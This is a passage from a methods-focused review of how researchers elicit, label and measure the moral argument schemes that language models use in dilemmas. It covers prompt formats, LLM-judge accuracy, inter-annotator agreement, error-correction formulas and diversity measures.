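| Refusals | Blocked scenarios excluded in advance | Up to ten attempts |

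The trolley study is by far the larger, with 425,600 responses from dozens of models. But those models, which include GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, are now old, and the newest came out in spring 2025. The study's figures are therefore a poor guide to how current models argue, though they are still useful for comparing one kind of question with another.

The consequence-duty gap, which is positive when consequentialist rationales outweigh deontological ones, depends on how the rationales are weighted. A response can contain several rationales (the average is 1.72), and the model judge lists them in order of relevance. The first counts fully, the second half, the third a third, and so on. If a response appeals mainly to saving the most lives and secondly to treating everyone as equals, the consequentialist share is 1 out of 1.5, or two thirds, and the deontological share is one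 third, so the gap is +0.33. With equal weights, the gap would be zero.

### How the question affects the argument

Every model in the trolley study used more consequentialist rationales when the groups were of unequal size and more deontological ones when they were equal. The dilemmas partly explain this, since "save the most lives" is a reason to choose five people over one but cannot decide between two groups of five. A model that cites numbers in the first case and equal treatment in the second may have the same moral outlook in both.

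The divergence was larger in more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Higher-scoring models were more consequentialist about unequal groups and more deontological about equal ones. Across all the dilemmas, MMLU score correlated only weakly with the gap (-0.23, not statistically significant), presumably because the two trends partly cancelled out.

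The gap also varied by demographic category. For reasoning written before the decision, it averaged 0.364 in dilemmas about age, 0.028 for fitness, -0.042 for social status and -0.143 for gender. Samway and colleagues suggest that people usually discuss age in terms of years left to live, and gender in terms of fairness and discrimination. The overall figure of 0.052 is the average of these four. Without the age dilemmas it would be -0.052, and the same models would appear to lean slightly towards duty. Whether models are "consequentialist" by this measure therefore depends on how many age dilemmas the researcher includes.

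The MoralChoice scenarios encourage practical reasoning, but they are also built around rules that someone might break, so a model can nearly always appeal to a rule. The dominance of value-based practical reasoning is therefore a little more informative than it would be if the dilemmas involved no rules.

Some evidence points the other way. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh et al., 2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including a trolley problem and a case of stolen food, and used a language model to assign each response to one of Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. About 86% of responses fell in the top two stages, and the average stage ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61 across dilemmas. It made no significant difference whether the prompt asked for a plain answer, step-by-step reasoning or the view of a moral philosopher.

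The two results are compatible if the stages are too coarse to show the change. "Save five lives" and "treat every life as equal" both sound principled, so a judge could easily place both near the top of Kohlberg's scale, although the first counts as consequentialist in the trolley study and the second as deontological. A model staying at one stage is therefore weak evidence that it keeps using the same kinds of argument.

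### Free answers and forced choices

Forcing a model to choose between two options makes verdicts easy to compare and stops the model from avoiding the dilemma by proposing a third. But real advice often includes a third option, which needs its own arguments. In the scholarship case, a model that had to pick "report" or "don't report" could not suggest a second essay, so it would have no reason to argue that this would teach the pupil more.

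*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) provides the best evidence on how forced choices affect models' answers. The study used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to choose one of five labels, such as "self at fault" or "no one at fault", and then explain their choice. The models also received a sample of the posts without any instructions. Removing the instructions changed 55% of the verdicts, whereas repeating the original question changed about 8%. The share of verdicts that blamed the writer fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Without instructions, the models mostly offered sympathy and practical advice, and about a fifth of their answers gave no verdict.

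Some of that 55% is probably labelling error, because a model judge sorted the free answers into the five labels. Two people who labelled a sample of 100 agreed only about two thirds of the time, although they agreed in 89% of cases on whether the writer shared the blame. The study did not classify arguments by scheme, but an argument has to support its verdict, so a format that changes half the verdicts very likely changes many of the arguments too.

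The wording of the instructions can have a similar effect. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) offered 12 models a compromise and a reframed option in addition to the two original actions. The standard prompt told them to consider ethics, feasibility and the resolution of the conflict. When the prompt mentioned only ethics, several models chose compromises less often and reframed options more often. A prompt that mentions feasibility also gives the model a premise for practical reasoning.

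Some prompts go further and name the categories. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) has a prompt that requires the model to name the ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or deontology, that best supports its conclusion. This makes the answers easy to sort, but the model may choose the framework after the argument, or write an argument to suit it. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, prescribe the form of the argument. Their ideal moral assistant derives concrete precepts from abstract values and then checks the consequences of each action against them. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can follow a pattern of moral reasoning, but it would be a poor way to discover which arguments a model tends to make, because nearly every argument would contain values and consequences by design.

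### The model's own verdict or an assigned side

Both main studies let the model argue for its own verdict. This shows how a model argues by default, but it doesn't separate the model's choice of arguments from its choice of verdict. Suppose a model recommends leniency in 90 out of 100 school cases. It will then mostly use arguments that support leniency, such as the harm of a punishment, rather than appeals to rules. A second model that usually recommends a report will seem to have a different repertoire, even if both models would use the same arguments for the same verdict.

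Researchers can separate the two by assigning sides. If each model argues once for a report and once against, all the models defend the same conclusions equally often. But models may argue less well for a side they would not choose. Henselmans and colleagues cite experiments in which models assigned the wrong answer to a factual question were less persuasive and conceded quickly. Moral dilemmas have no agreed wrong answer, but a model might still argue less forcefully for a verdict it would normally reject.

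A researcher can also assign a moral theory. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) put 27 trolley problems to models under ten ethical perspectives, including virtue ethics, egoism and altruism. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) assigned deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics to three small open models and varied the wording of the question within each theory. They translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. Up to 78% of the pairs contained a contradiction, although each scenario supplied only three pairs and the rate was negligible in some cases. Telling a model to reason as a utilitarian evidently doesn't guarantee consistent utilitarian arguments. The resulting arguments show what the model can produce on request, which may be a much broader range than it uses unprompted.

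### Everyday dilemmas and real conversations

People rarely ask chatbots about dilemmas involving runaway cars. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) instead offers 1,360 dilemmas from daily life, each with two actions and the values behind them. Henselmans and colleagues are already running their protocol on this dataset. However, a language model generated the dilemmas, and *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) warns that synthetic dilemmas may miss the trade-offs people face. That study therefore takes its dilemmas from Reddit, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva do.

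Real posts are long and one-sided, and how the writer tells the story can change a model's verdict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model rewrite the posts in the third person, 27.3% of verdicts changed, compared with 7.5% for trivial edits such as a change in the weather. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts, covering all kinds of edits, and found the central conflict intact in every one. Asking a model "What should I do?" can therefore produce a different verdict from asking "What should she do?", even when the facts are the same.

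Writers of dilemmas also decide how much to say about outcomes. Stating in the scholarship case that the pupil will have to leave the school supplies the main premise of an argument from consequences. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compared about 100 dilemmas with and without stated consequences, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each made the same decision in both versions of 84% to 88% of them. The study did not compare the arguments, which could have changed much more than the decisions.

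The online debates behind EthiX cover policy questions such as the death penalty, where people can cite statistics, experts and other countries. A personal dilemma about one pupil leaves little room for such evidence. So a model that never appeals to experts in MoralChoice might do so regularly in a debate on sentencing.

All of these are single questions, but people often seek moral advice in long conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real use, describes one pattern in which an AI told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating or careers, and the users kept coming back for approval. These conversations ran from about ten to more than 200 exchanges. A conversation like this gives the model material that a single question lacks, such as a promise from an earlier message. Reminding the user of that promise would be an argument from commitment.

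*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studied real use on a much larger scale. It used models to extract the values that Claude expressed in 308,210 conversations on subjective matters from one week in February 2025. The values depended heavily on the task. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in questions about controversial events. Claude also often repeated the user's values, for instance by answering an appeal to authenticity with one of its own. The study counted values, not schemes, and the most common ones, helpfulness and professionalism, have little to do with moral argument. But the repetition makes it harder to classify a model's arguments from conversations, because some of them may originate with the user. A single prompt avoids that problem and gives every model the same input.

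### Repeats, refusals and language

One answer per dilemma is enough for a rough count of schemes over many dilemmas, but it can't show how much a model's answers to the same dilemma vary. Suppose a model would argue from consequences 70% of the time in a given dilemma and from a rule 30% of the time. A single answer would show only one of these arguments, and a low temperature would make the argument from a rule even less likely. Henselmans and colleagues collected one answer per dilemma at a low temperature, so they may have missed some of the variety. Five answers at a temperature of 1.0, as in the trolley study, would usually include both arguments.

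Repeating a prompt matters most in ambiguous cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for each verdict three times. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict every time for 96.1% of posts, and DeepSeek V3 did so for 86.6%. After edits to the post, verdicts of "no one at fault" changed 54% of the time, compared with 9% for verdicts that blamed only the other person. The MoralChoice scenarios were chosen for their ambiguity, so a single answer to each probably depends more on chance than it would in clearer cases. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) recommends repeating each prompt in a fresh context and adding versions that differ in a single relevant feature. Models can also favour an option because of its position, so if the prompt lists options, researchers should present them in both orders, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) does.

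Researchers can easily lose refusals from their data. Scherrer and colleagues told models not to reply that a language model cannot answer moral questions. Samway and colleagues repeated each question until they got a valid answer, though many of the invalid answers only had formatting errors. Both methods produce a more complete dataset, as does removing blocked scenarios. But a model that refuses may give a reason, such as a rule against helping with self-harm, and that reason is also a moral argument. Leaving out the topics that trigger refusals could make a model seem to rely on rules less than it does.

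Most of this evidence is in English. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that utilitarian reasoning dominated in five of six languages and deontological reasoning dominated in the sixth, Hindi. According to *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), most such comparisons change the language of the question and the language of the model's reasoning together, so they can't show which matters. A researcher could separate the two by asking in Hindi and having the model reason in English, then doing the reverse. Such a difference would not be unique to models, since bilingual people also often make more utilitarian choices in a foreign language.

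### A design that varies the question

A study could present the same moral conflict in several forms to distinguish a model's habits from the effects of one kind of question. The last column is a guess for the study to test.

| Form | The scholarship case | Arguments likely to be common |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choice | I'm the teacher. What should I do? | Practical reasoning, values |
| Judgement of a past act | A teacher reported the pupil. Was she right? | Established rule, exceptional case |
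| Comparison | The school let another pupil off last year. Should it let this one off? | Analogy, fairness |
| Policy | Should schools take scholarships away from pupils who copy? | Consequences, example, expert opinion |

Each model would produce 1,200 arguments, from 100 conflicts in four forms each, with three answers to each prompt. Half of the conflicts could come from real posts, and researchers could write the other half, with equal numbers about harm, promises, fairness and loyalty. The researchers would ask for a view and the reasons for it, without naming a theory or listing options. Each model would generate every answer in a fresh context at its default temperature, and refusals would form a separate category. For 25 of the conflicts, each model would also argue once for each side in all four forms, adding 200 arguments per model.

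Suppose value-based practical reasoning makes up 70% of a model's arguments about personal choices. If its share is between 60% and 70% in the other three forms, the model has a strong habit of arguing this way. If its share falls to 20% in the policy questions, the type of question accounted for most of the 70%. With 100 conflicts per form, the margin of error on a share of 70% is about nine percentage points, so a fall to 65% would mean little. The arguments for assigned sides help explain a narrow result. If a model appeals to fairness only when it is assigned a side, it can make the argument but rarely does so by default.

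## Labelling the arguments and checking the labels

A study that collects 1,400 arguments from each of nine models has 12,600 texts to label. Few teams can pay trained people to read that many, so a model judge does most of the labelling, and its mistakes end up in the results. If it often mislabels other schemes as arguments from consequences, the results will overstate how often each model argues from consequences.

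### From text to label

The advice to spare the scholarship pupil contains at least three arguments: one from consequences, one from fairness and one from alternatives (the rewritten essay). A researcher who splits the text before labelling it will record all three, but Henselmans and colleagues allow only one label per text.

Splitting a text into premises and conclusions takes judgement. In *Annotating Argument Schemes*, Visser, Lawrence and colleagues (2020) labelled a transcript of the first 2016 presidential debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Earlier annotators had divided the transcript into statements and connected them with 505 links from premise to conclusion, but some of those links were not arguments. In one case the earlier annotators had probably taken the word "so" as a sign of a conclusion when Trump was only joking about reaching Pennsylvania Avenue one way or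 another. Speakers also repeat themselves, and restating a claim does not provide a premise for it.

Annotators who have to find the arguments as well as label them can get very different results. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues describe an exercise with Swedish newspaper editorials in which one annotator found twice as many schemes as another, and one annotator's most common scheme was another's rarest. Their own dataset, EthiX, mostly avoids this problem because it consists of short contributions to Kialo, a website for structured debates. The contributions average 19 to 26 tokens, depending on the scheme. The responses in the trolley study by Samway and colleagues average 136 words, so they have much more room for several arguments.

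The next step is to fill in what the text leaves out. Just over half of the EthiX claims had no stated conclusion, so the annotators took one from the claim being replied to or from the main thesis of the debate. They labelled the completed argument but kept the original wording in the dataset to avoid adding their own interpretation. A model tested on EthiX is therefore given less information than the annotators used, though it usually gets the debate question too.

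Classifying a text with several arguments also requires a rule for counting them. Samway and colleagues compare five such rules. Suppose the judge finds one consequentialist rationale and then two deontological ones in a response. With equal weights, the response is 33% consequentialist. The figure rises to 50% if the first rationale gets half the weight, 55% under the study's own rank-based weights, and 100% if only the first rationale counts. All of these figures are valid, so a reader has to know which rule each study used before comparing their results.

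### An argument in the Argument Scheme Key

Coders who choose directly from 60 definitions tend to settle on the first that seems to fit. Visser and colleagues therefore wrote the Argument Scheme Key, modelled on the keys biologists use to identify plants and animals. It is a series of either-or choices, each leading to another choice or to a scheme. Lawrence, Visser and Reed built the key into annotation software, which they describe in *An Online Annotation Assistant for Argument Schemes* (2019).

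One contribution to a debate about abortion claims that legal access "improves the health and safety of pregnant people". To classify it with the Key, the EthiX annotators first added the missing conclusion, that pregnant people should have the right to choose abortion. Their answers were as follows.

| Choice in the Key | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the argument rely on a source's opinion or character? | No |
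| Is the conclusion about a course of action? | Yes |
| Does the argument focus on the outcome of the action? | Yes |
| Does the conclusion promote a positive outcome? | Yes |
| Does the course of action assist someone else? | No |
| Does the course of action promote a goal? | Yes |

This path ends at the scheme "argument from positive consequences". The second answer depends entirely on the conclusion that the annotators added, since the original sentence contains no recommendation. The fifth answer is debatable, because a law that makes pregnant people safer does seem to assist someone.

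The advice about the scholarship pupil would follow the same path for the first three choices. At the fourth, a coder could say that leniency promotes a good outcome (the pupil stays at school) or avoids a bad one (she has to leave). A coder who chose the good outcome would then have to say whether leniency assists someone else. It plainly assists the pupil, and that answer leads away from argument from consequences. The Key makes coders consider the same features in the same order and shows where two coders' choices first differed, but coders still have to judge what counts as assistance.

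### How often people agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the annotators agree no more often than chance predicts, and 1 means they always agree. Correcting for chance matters most when one label dominates. Visser and colleagues also had their annotators sort the debate arguments into first-order and second-order, as in the periodic table of arguments. The annotators agreed 98% of the time, but nearly all the arguments were first-order, so kappa was only 0.658.

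The same would apply to moral dilemmas in which value-based practical reasoning makes up 70% of the labels. Two coders who each gave that label to a random 70% of the texts would agree 58% of the time on whether it applied (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If real coders agreed 80% of the time, kappa would be just 0.52.

Visser and colleagues report a kappa of 0.723 for Walton's schemes on about fifty arguments, which is conventionally called "substantial" agreement. Both annotators had training in argument analysis. They used a decision tree that Visser and colleagues later developed into the Key, so the figure doesn't strictly apply to the Key. In EthiX, where the annotators did use the Key, kappa was 0.523, or "moderate". To measure this, a doctoral student relabelled 90 arguments about masks, Covid vaccines and cannibalism after an introduction to the schemes and ten practice arguments.

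Other guides have produced lower agreement. Visser and colleagues mention one, based on a different system of schemes, with which non-experts reached an agreement of 0.1, which rose to 0.307 after more training and better instructions. Merging categories can always raise agreement, and Visser and colleagues criticise an earlier study of school pupils' arguments for reducing nine schemes to four, apparently just for that purpose.

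Like EthiX, the debate transcript has no label for value-based practical reasoning. Visser and colleagues left it out because they used only Walton's 60 main schemes and it is a subtype of practical reasoning. They found that they needed it, or something like it, in the one relevant example, where Clinton proposed to raise taxes on the wealthy because it was time they "paid their fair share". One annotator labelled this practical reasoning and the other an argument from values. So the agreement figures don't measure how consistently annotators recognise value-based practical reasoning.

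### How accurately models label schemes

*Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2025) tests seven models as labellers and reports the results mainly as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Suppose a model labels 20 arguments as analogies, 12 of them correctly, and misses four other analogies. Its precision is 12 out of 20, or 0.60, and its recall is 12 out of 16, or 0.75. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the schemes, so a scheme with 50 examples counts as much as one with 170.

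The models had to label all 686 EthiX arguments using seven classes, one of which combined positive and negative consequences. They also labelled 394 arguments from NLAS, a dataset that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 generated by filling in Walton's schemes on 50 topics. From NLAS, the researchers used only the four schemes that also occur in EthiX: example, cause to effect, expert opinion and analogy.

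Each model was tested in eight set-ups, which combined either no examples or two per scheme with one of four prompts: a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, one that included Walton's definitions, and one that included descriptions written by ChatGPT. The table gives each model's best macro F1 across these set-ups.

| Model | EthiX, seven classes | EthiX, unstated parts only | EthiX, four classes | NLAS, four classes |
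|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Grok-2 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.79 |

Examples helped most. Claude scored 0.56 with a plain prompt, 0.61 with two examples per scheme, and 0.65 with ChatGPT's descriptions as well. Step-by-step reasoning lowered its score in both conditions, and the researchers found no real benefit from putting the steps of the Key into the prompt. The best scores are slightly inflated because they come from the same arguments the researchers used to compare the set-ups. Someone who had to pick a prompt in advance might have got 0.55 from the same model.

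A small classifier trained on the task can do nearly as well. In the original EthiX paper, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues fine-tuned a model called ERNIE, which scored 0.63 on a harder version of the task that required telling positive from negative consequences. Its score fell to 0.52 when the test debate's topic was missing from the training data. Such a classifier would probably lose accuracy on personal dilemmas too, since EthiX consists of public debates.

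All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models are far more capable, but they may not score much higher on EthiX because people also disagree about the labels. The human coders' kappa of 0.523 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 60%, given the mix of schemes in EthiX. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the dataset's labels 65% of the time, on a slightly easier task. It was about as close to the official labels as the second human coder was, so many of its "errors" may be defensible readings.

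### Why generated arguments are easy to label

Claude scored 0.72 on the human arguments in EthiX and 0.99 on the generated ones in NLAS when both used the same four schemes, so the number of classes doesn't explain the gap. Unstated conclusions can't explain most of it either, because the larger models did nearly as well on the EthiX arguments with missing parts as on all of EthiX.

The most likely explanation is that the schemes are explicit in the NLAS arguments. One of them begins by stating that Dr Nora Volkow "is an expert in neuroscience and drug abuse research", then gives her claim about cannabis and ends with a conclusion, each under its own heading. A judge can label it by matching its words to the definition of argument from expert opinion. With the EthiX counterpart, "Masks reduce Covid transmission according to WHO", the judge has to recognise that WHO is an expert and that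 the argument depends on this.

A model's moral defence falls somewhere between the two. It is easier to label than a hurried remark on a debate site because models write complete sentences and often name the value they appeal to. But nobody has asked them to fill in a scheme, and they may leave premises unstated and combine several arguments, as the advice to the teacher does.

The choice of schemes makes the judge's task even harder. Arguments from expert opinion and from analogy look quite different, but value-based practical reasoning, practical inference, values and consequences can all describe the same recommendation. A judge that scored 1.00 on NLAS might therefore do poorly with the thirteen schemes of Henselmans and colleagues. Researchers can find out only by testing the judge on the kind of text they want to study.

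### Frequent confusions

The models in the 2025 study most often mislabelled arguments from cause to effect, usually as arguments from consequences or from example. One EthiX argument of this type is that palliative care is very expensive, so people who choose euthanasia are more likely to be poor. By itself, this is a prediction. But a reader who knows the debate is about whether to legalise euthanasia will naturally add "so we should not", which makes the prediction the premise of an argument from negative consequences.

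"If the teacher reports her, the pupil will lose her scholarship" could be labelled cause to effect if it is meant to establish what will happen, or consequences if it is meant to settle what the teacher should do. People also had trouble with cause to effect, which was one of the two EthiX schemes with low agreement. The other was alternatives, where agreement was low because everyday arguments often compare options that don't exclude each other.

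Arguments from expert opinion ranked second among the errors on EthiX, and the models again mislabelled many of them as arguments from consequences or examples. The claim about masks and WHO, for instance, cites a source but also mentions a benefit. The question about sources comes first in the Key, so a coder who follows it labels such an argument before reaching the question about outcomes, whereas a model that chooses directly from a list has no set order to follow.

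Both errors add to the count of arguments from consequences. In studies of moral dilemmas, the confusion with cause to effect should matter less, because nearly every text ends with a recommendation and the thirteen schemes don't include cause to effect. The confusion with expert opinion could still occur. A judge that applies the label "value-based practical reasoning" broadly would instead undercount arguments from consequences.

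### Labelling step by step

People agree more when they use a decision tree, so it seems reasonable to give one to a model. Heinrich, Al-Khatib and Stein (2025), in *Multi-Class versus Means-End*, tried this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They reduced the Key to three questions that separate four schemes. If the conclusion is about a course of action, the label is "consequences". If not, and the argument explicitly mentions values, the label is "values". Otherwise, the label is "cause to effect" if the argument relies on a causal relation and "example" if it doesn't.

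The model did worse with the questions than when it chose directly from the four definitions. Its macro F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.44 on EthiX and from 0.44 to 0.33 on the presidential debate. BERT, an older and much smaller language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the same data, also did worse with the stepwise method, but its macro F1 on EthiX fell only from 0.72 to 0.68. Each comparison uses 40 arguments, ten per scheme, so small differences mean little.

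Most errors on arguments from consequences occurred at the first question. GPT-4o-mini correctly recognised a conclusion about a course of action in only three of the ten EthiX arguments from consequences, probably because the conclusion was unstated. For example, "Capitalism inevitably leads to various forms of exploitation" is about a course of action only if the reader adds that we should give up capitalism. The human annotators had added such conclusions before they used the Key, whereas the model got only the original text.

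A mistake at the first question also can't be corrected later, because the later questions never lead back to consequences. An argument from example needs three correct answers in a row. If each answer is correct 80% of the time and the errors are independent, only about 51% of such arguments will get the right label. The stepwise method does let researchers see which question the model got wrong. They could probably improve the method by having the model write out the full argument first, as the EthiX annotators did.

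### How errors distort a share

A model's repertoire is the share of its arguments that use each scheme. Macro F1 doesn't show whether the judge's errors cancel out in these shares, but the precision and recall that Heinrich and colleagues report for each scheme do. When GPT-4o-mini chose directly, it had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.59 for arguments from consequences on EthiX. It found all ten of them, but the precision implies that it gave the label to about 17 arguments. This raised the share of arguments from consequences from the true 25% to about 42%.

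With the stepwise method, recall was 0.30 and precision 0.43, which means that the model gave the label to about seven of the 40 arguments (about 18%), three of them correctly. So the same model made consequences look either much too common or too rare in the same arguments, depending on the procedure.

A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. The false-positive rate is the share of arguments with other schemes that the judge wrongly labels as consequences. With direct choice, it was seven out of 30, or 0.23. The reported share is made up of correct and incorrect labels:

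reported share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For the 40 arguments, this is (0.425 − 0.233) / (1.00 − 0.233), which gives the correct share, 0.25. If the same judge labels half of a new model's arguments as consequences, the corrected share is (0.50 − 0.233) / 0.767, or about 35%.

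That 35% is very uncertain because the sample is so small, and the correction mostly shows that the original 50% is unreliable. Seven errors in 30 arguments are compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from about 12% to 41%, which would put the corrected share anywhere from 43% down to 15%. Ten correct answers out of ten are compatible with a recall as low as about 0.72, which would raise the corrected share to 55%.

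The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new texts. Heinrich and colleagues tested equal numbers of arguments from four schemes. If most of the false positives were arguments from cause to effect, and the new model rarely uses that scheme, the false-positive rate will be lower on the new texts and the corrected share will be too low. When recall is close to the false-positive rate, as with the stepwise method (0.30 and 0.13), small errors in either change the result a lot. The formula can also give a negative share, which shows that the error rates don't fit the new texts.

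Comparisons between models are safer if the judge has the same error rates on each model. The difference between two reported shares is then the true difference multiplied by the gap between recall and the false-positive rate. With direct choice, a true difference of 20 percentage points would appear as about 15, with the models still in the right order. But if one model often names values and another leaves them implicit, the judge may well make different errors on the two, and a difference could appear between models that argue in the same way.

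### How the two main studies checked their labels

Samway and colleagues compared their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human labels and reported an F1 of 0.82. This is a good score for a task with sixteen rationales and several possible labels per text, though it can't be carried over to a study of schemes. One machine-learning graduate student labelled 64 responses and another labelled eight, so their kappa of 0.808 was calculated from only eight texts.

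The 64 responses average fewer than two rationales each, so they provide about 110 labels, or about seven per type of rationale, and the rarer types may not have occurred at all. The responses came from only two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and all of them were to prompts in which the reasoning precedes the decision. Nobody checked whether the judge is equally accurate on explanations written after the decision.

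The F1 score also doesn't measure whether the errors favour one moral theory. If the judge had wrongly moved a net 2.6% of the weighted labels from deontological to consequentialist rationales, that would account for the whole average consequence-duty gap, and an F1 of 0.82 is compatible with an error of that size.

Henselmans and colleagues used a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to label the schemes, which they considered the most capable model for this task. They don't report comparing its labels with those of humans or a second judge. The 89.6% agreement in their abstract comes from a later stage, in which two judges decided whether a model's answers to the critical questions had failed. It therefore has no bearing on the finding about value-based practical reasoning.

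Suppose, for example, that the judge recognises 95% of the real cases of value-based practical reasoning but also gives that label to 40% of the other arguments. A reported share of 70% would then correspond to a true share of about 55%. If the false-positive rate were 10%, the true share would be about 71%. No one has measured these rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on these texts, so both are possible. Value-based practical reasoning would still be the most common scheme in either case, and that finding is fairly secure unless the judge is much less accurate than in these examples.

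Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the nine models under study, so it labelled its own arguments. This might make it better at recognising what they appeal to, or more inclined to see values in them that another judge would miss. Because the judge chose the critical questions to match its label, a wrong label would have led to questions about an argument the model hadn't made.

### A minimum standard for validation

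Before a study reports a model's repertoire, at least two people should label a sample of the study's own texts. They should work independently, without knowing which model wrote a text or how the judge labelled it. The sample should include texts from every model, and both reasoning and justifications if the study compares them. The coders need the same written guide as the judge, with rules for splitting texts, restoring missing premises and choosing a scheme when several fit.

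It is more efficient to sample separately from the texts that the judge gave a label and the texts that it didn't, because a purely random sample may contain few examples of a scheme. If arguments from consequences make up 12% of the texts, 200 random texts will contain only about 24 of them. Suppose the judge labels 700 of 1,000 texts as value-based practical reasoning. Two people read 50 of these and accept the label for 40, which suggests that about 560 of the 700 are correct. They also read 100 of the other 300 texts and find 20 that should have had the label, which suggests that the judge missed about 60. The estimate is then 620 texts, or 62%, with a margin of error of about eight points.

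This method needs no error rates from another dataset. Each coder works through 150 texts, which takes about 12 hours at five minutes a text. To find out whether the judge treats all the models alike, researchers would need such a sample for each model they want to compare closely.

The published results should include kappa for the two human coders, a table of which schemes the judge confused with which, and the corrected shares with their margins of error. A second judge from another developer would also be useful, since it can label every text and show where the two judges' labels differ. But it can't replace the human coders, because both models may tend to attribute a goal and a value to arguments that have neither.

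When the coders disagree, the study should keep both labels. It can then report how often the judge matched at least one. If most disagreements are between value-based practical reasoning and consequences, the researchers should also report results with the two schemes combined, since the choice between them may depend more on the reader than on the model.

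## Measuring how narrow the repertoire is

Henselmans and colleagues found value-based practical reasoning in about 72% of the reasoning texts and 67% of the justifications. Argument from consequences was second, with about 8% and 16%. Five of the thirteen schemes received fewer than ten labels each: expert opinion, popular opinion, example, analogy and practical inference (practical reasoning without a stated value).

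The paper gives percentages for only the two most common schemes. But for each of the eight, it reports how often a text's scheme stayed the same in the justification, with a confidence interval. The width of each interval depends on the number of texts, so working backwards gives the approximate number of the 1,600 reasoning texts that used each scheme.

| Scheme | Reasoning texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
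| Value-based practical reasoning | 1,155 | 72% |
| Consequences | 132 | 8% |
| Established rule | 104 | 7% |
| Need for help | 58 | 4% |
| Values | 56 | 4% |
| Distress | 49 | 3% |
| Exceptional case | 25 | 2% |
| Slippery slope | 5 | 0.3% |
| All other schemes | 16 | 1% |

The last row combines the five missing schemes with the 45 or so fallback schemes, so the judge rarely used the fallback list.

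"Missing" here means that a scheme was almost never the most prominent one in a text. If a model appealed to popular opinion in the middle of an argument about what a teacher values, for example by writing that most teachers would give a first offender a warning, the judge would record only the argument about values. The absence of practical inference is the least informative of the five, because the judge could choose value-based practical reasoning whenever a text mentioned a value, and moral advice nearly always does. The other four absences are more interesting, since people do defend moral choices by pointing to a similar case or to what a wiser person would do, and both would be possible in most of these dilemmas.

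### The effective number of schemes

Counting the schemes that appear at least once is a poor measure of breadth, since a scheme with five texts counts as much as one with 1,155. A better measure is the effective number of schemes, which ecologists use in the same form to describe the diversity of species:

effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

If a model uses four schemes equally often, each share is 0.25, the squared shares add up to 0.25, and the effective number is four. If one of the four has 97% of the texts and the others have 1% each, the effective number is 1.06. The sum of squares is also the chance that two texts drawn at random have the same scheme.

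The effective number of schemes in the reasoning texts is about 1.87, using all the counts in the table. It can't exceed about 1.9 however the remaining 20% is divided, because the squares of the two largest shares, 0.72 and 0.08, add up to about 0.525 and further schemes can only increase the sum. Two reasoning texts chosen at random would have the same scheme more than half the time. The effective number for the justifications is about 2.1.

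These figures pool eight models. Pooling can hide narrowness, since models that each used a single, different scheme would look broad together, but it can't create narrowness in the same way. The typical model is therefore probably no broader than the pool, although one or two could be. Individual models are harder to compare because each contributed only 200 reasoning texts. At that sample size, a share of 72% has a margin of error of about six points. The effective number of schemes could then be between 1.6 and 2.2, so scores of 2.0 and 1.8 wouldn't show that one model is broader than another.

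The result also depends on how accurately the judge applied the label for the largest class. If the judge applied it too often and the true share was 55%, the effective number could be as high as 3.

Entropy is the usual alternative. It multiplies each share by the logarithm of that share, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

entropy = −(sum of share × log share)

Entropy is zero if every text has the same scheme and highest if all schemes are equally common. Raising e to the power of the entropy (with natural logarithms) converts it to a number of schemes, about 3 for the reasoning texts. This is higher than the effective number of 1.9 because entropy gives more weight to rare schemes. Neither figure is more correct, but the effective number is more useful for judging how predictable a model's next argument is, and entropy is more useful for judging how much of the catalogue the model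 ever uses.

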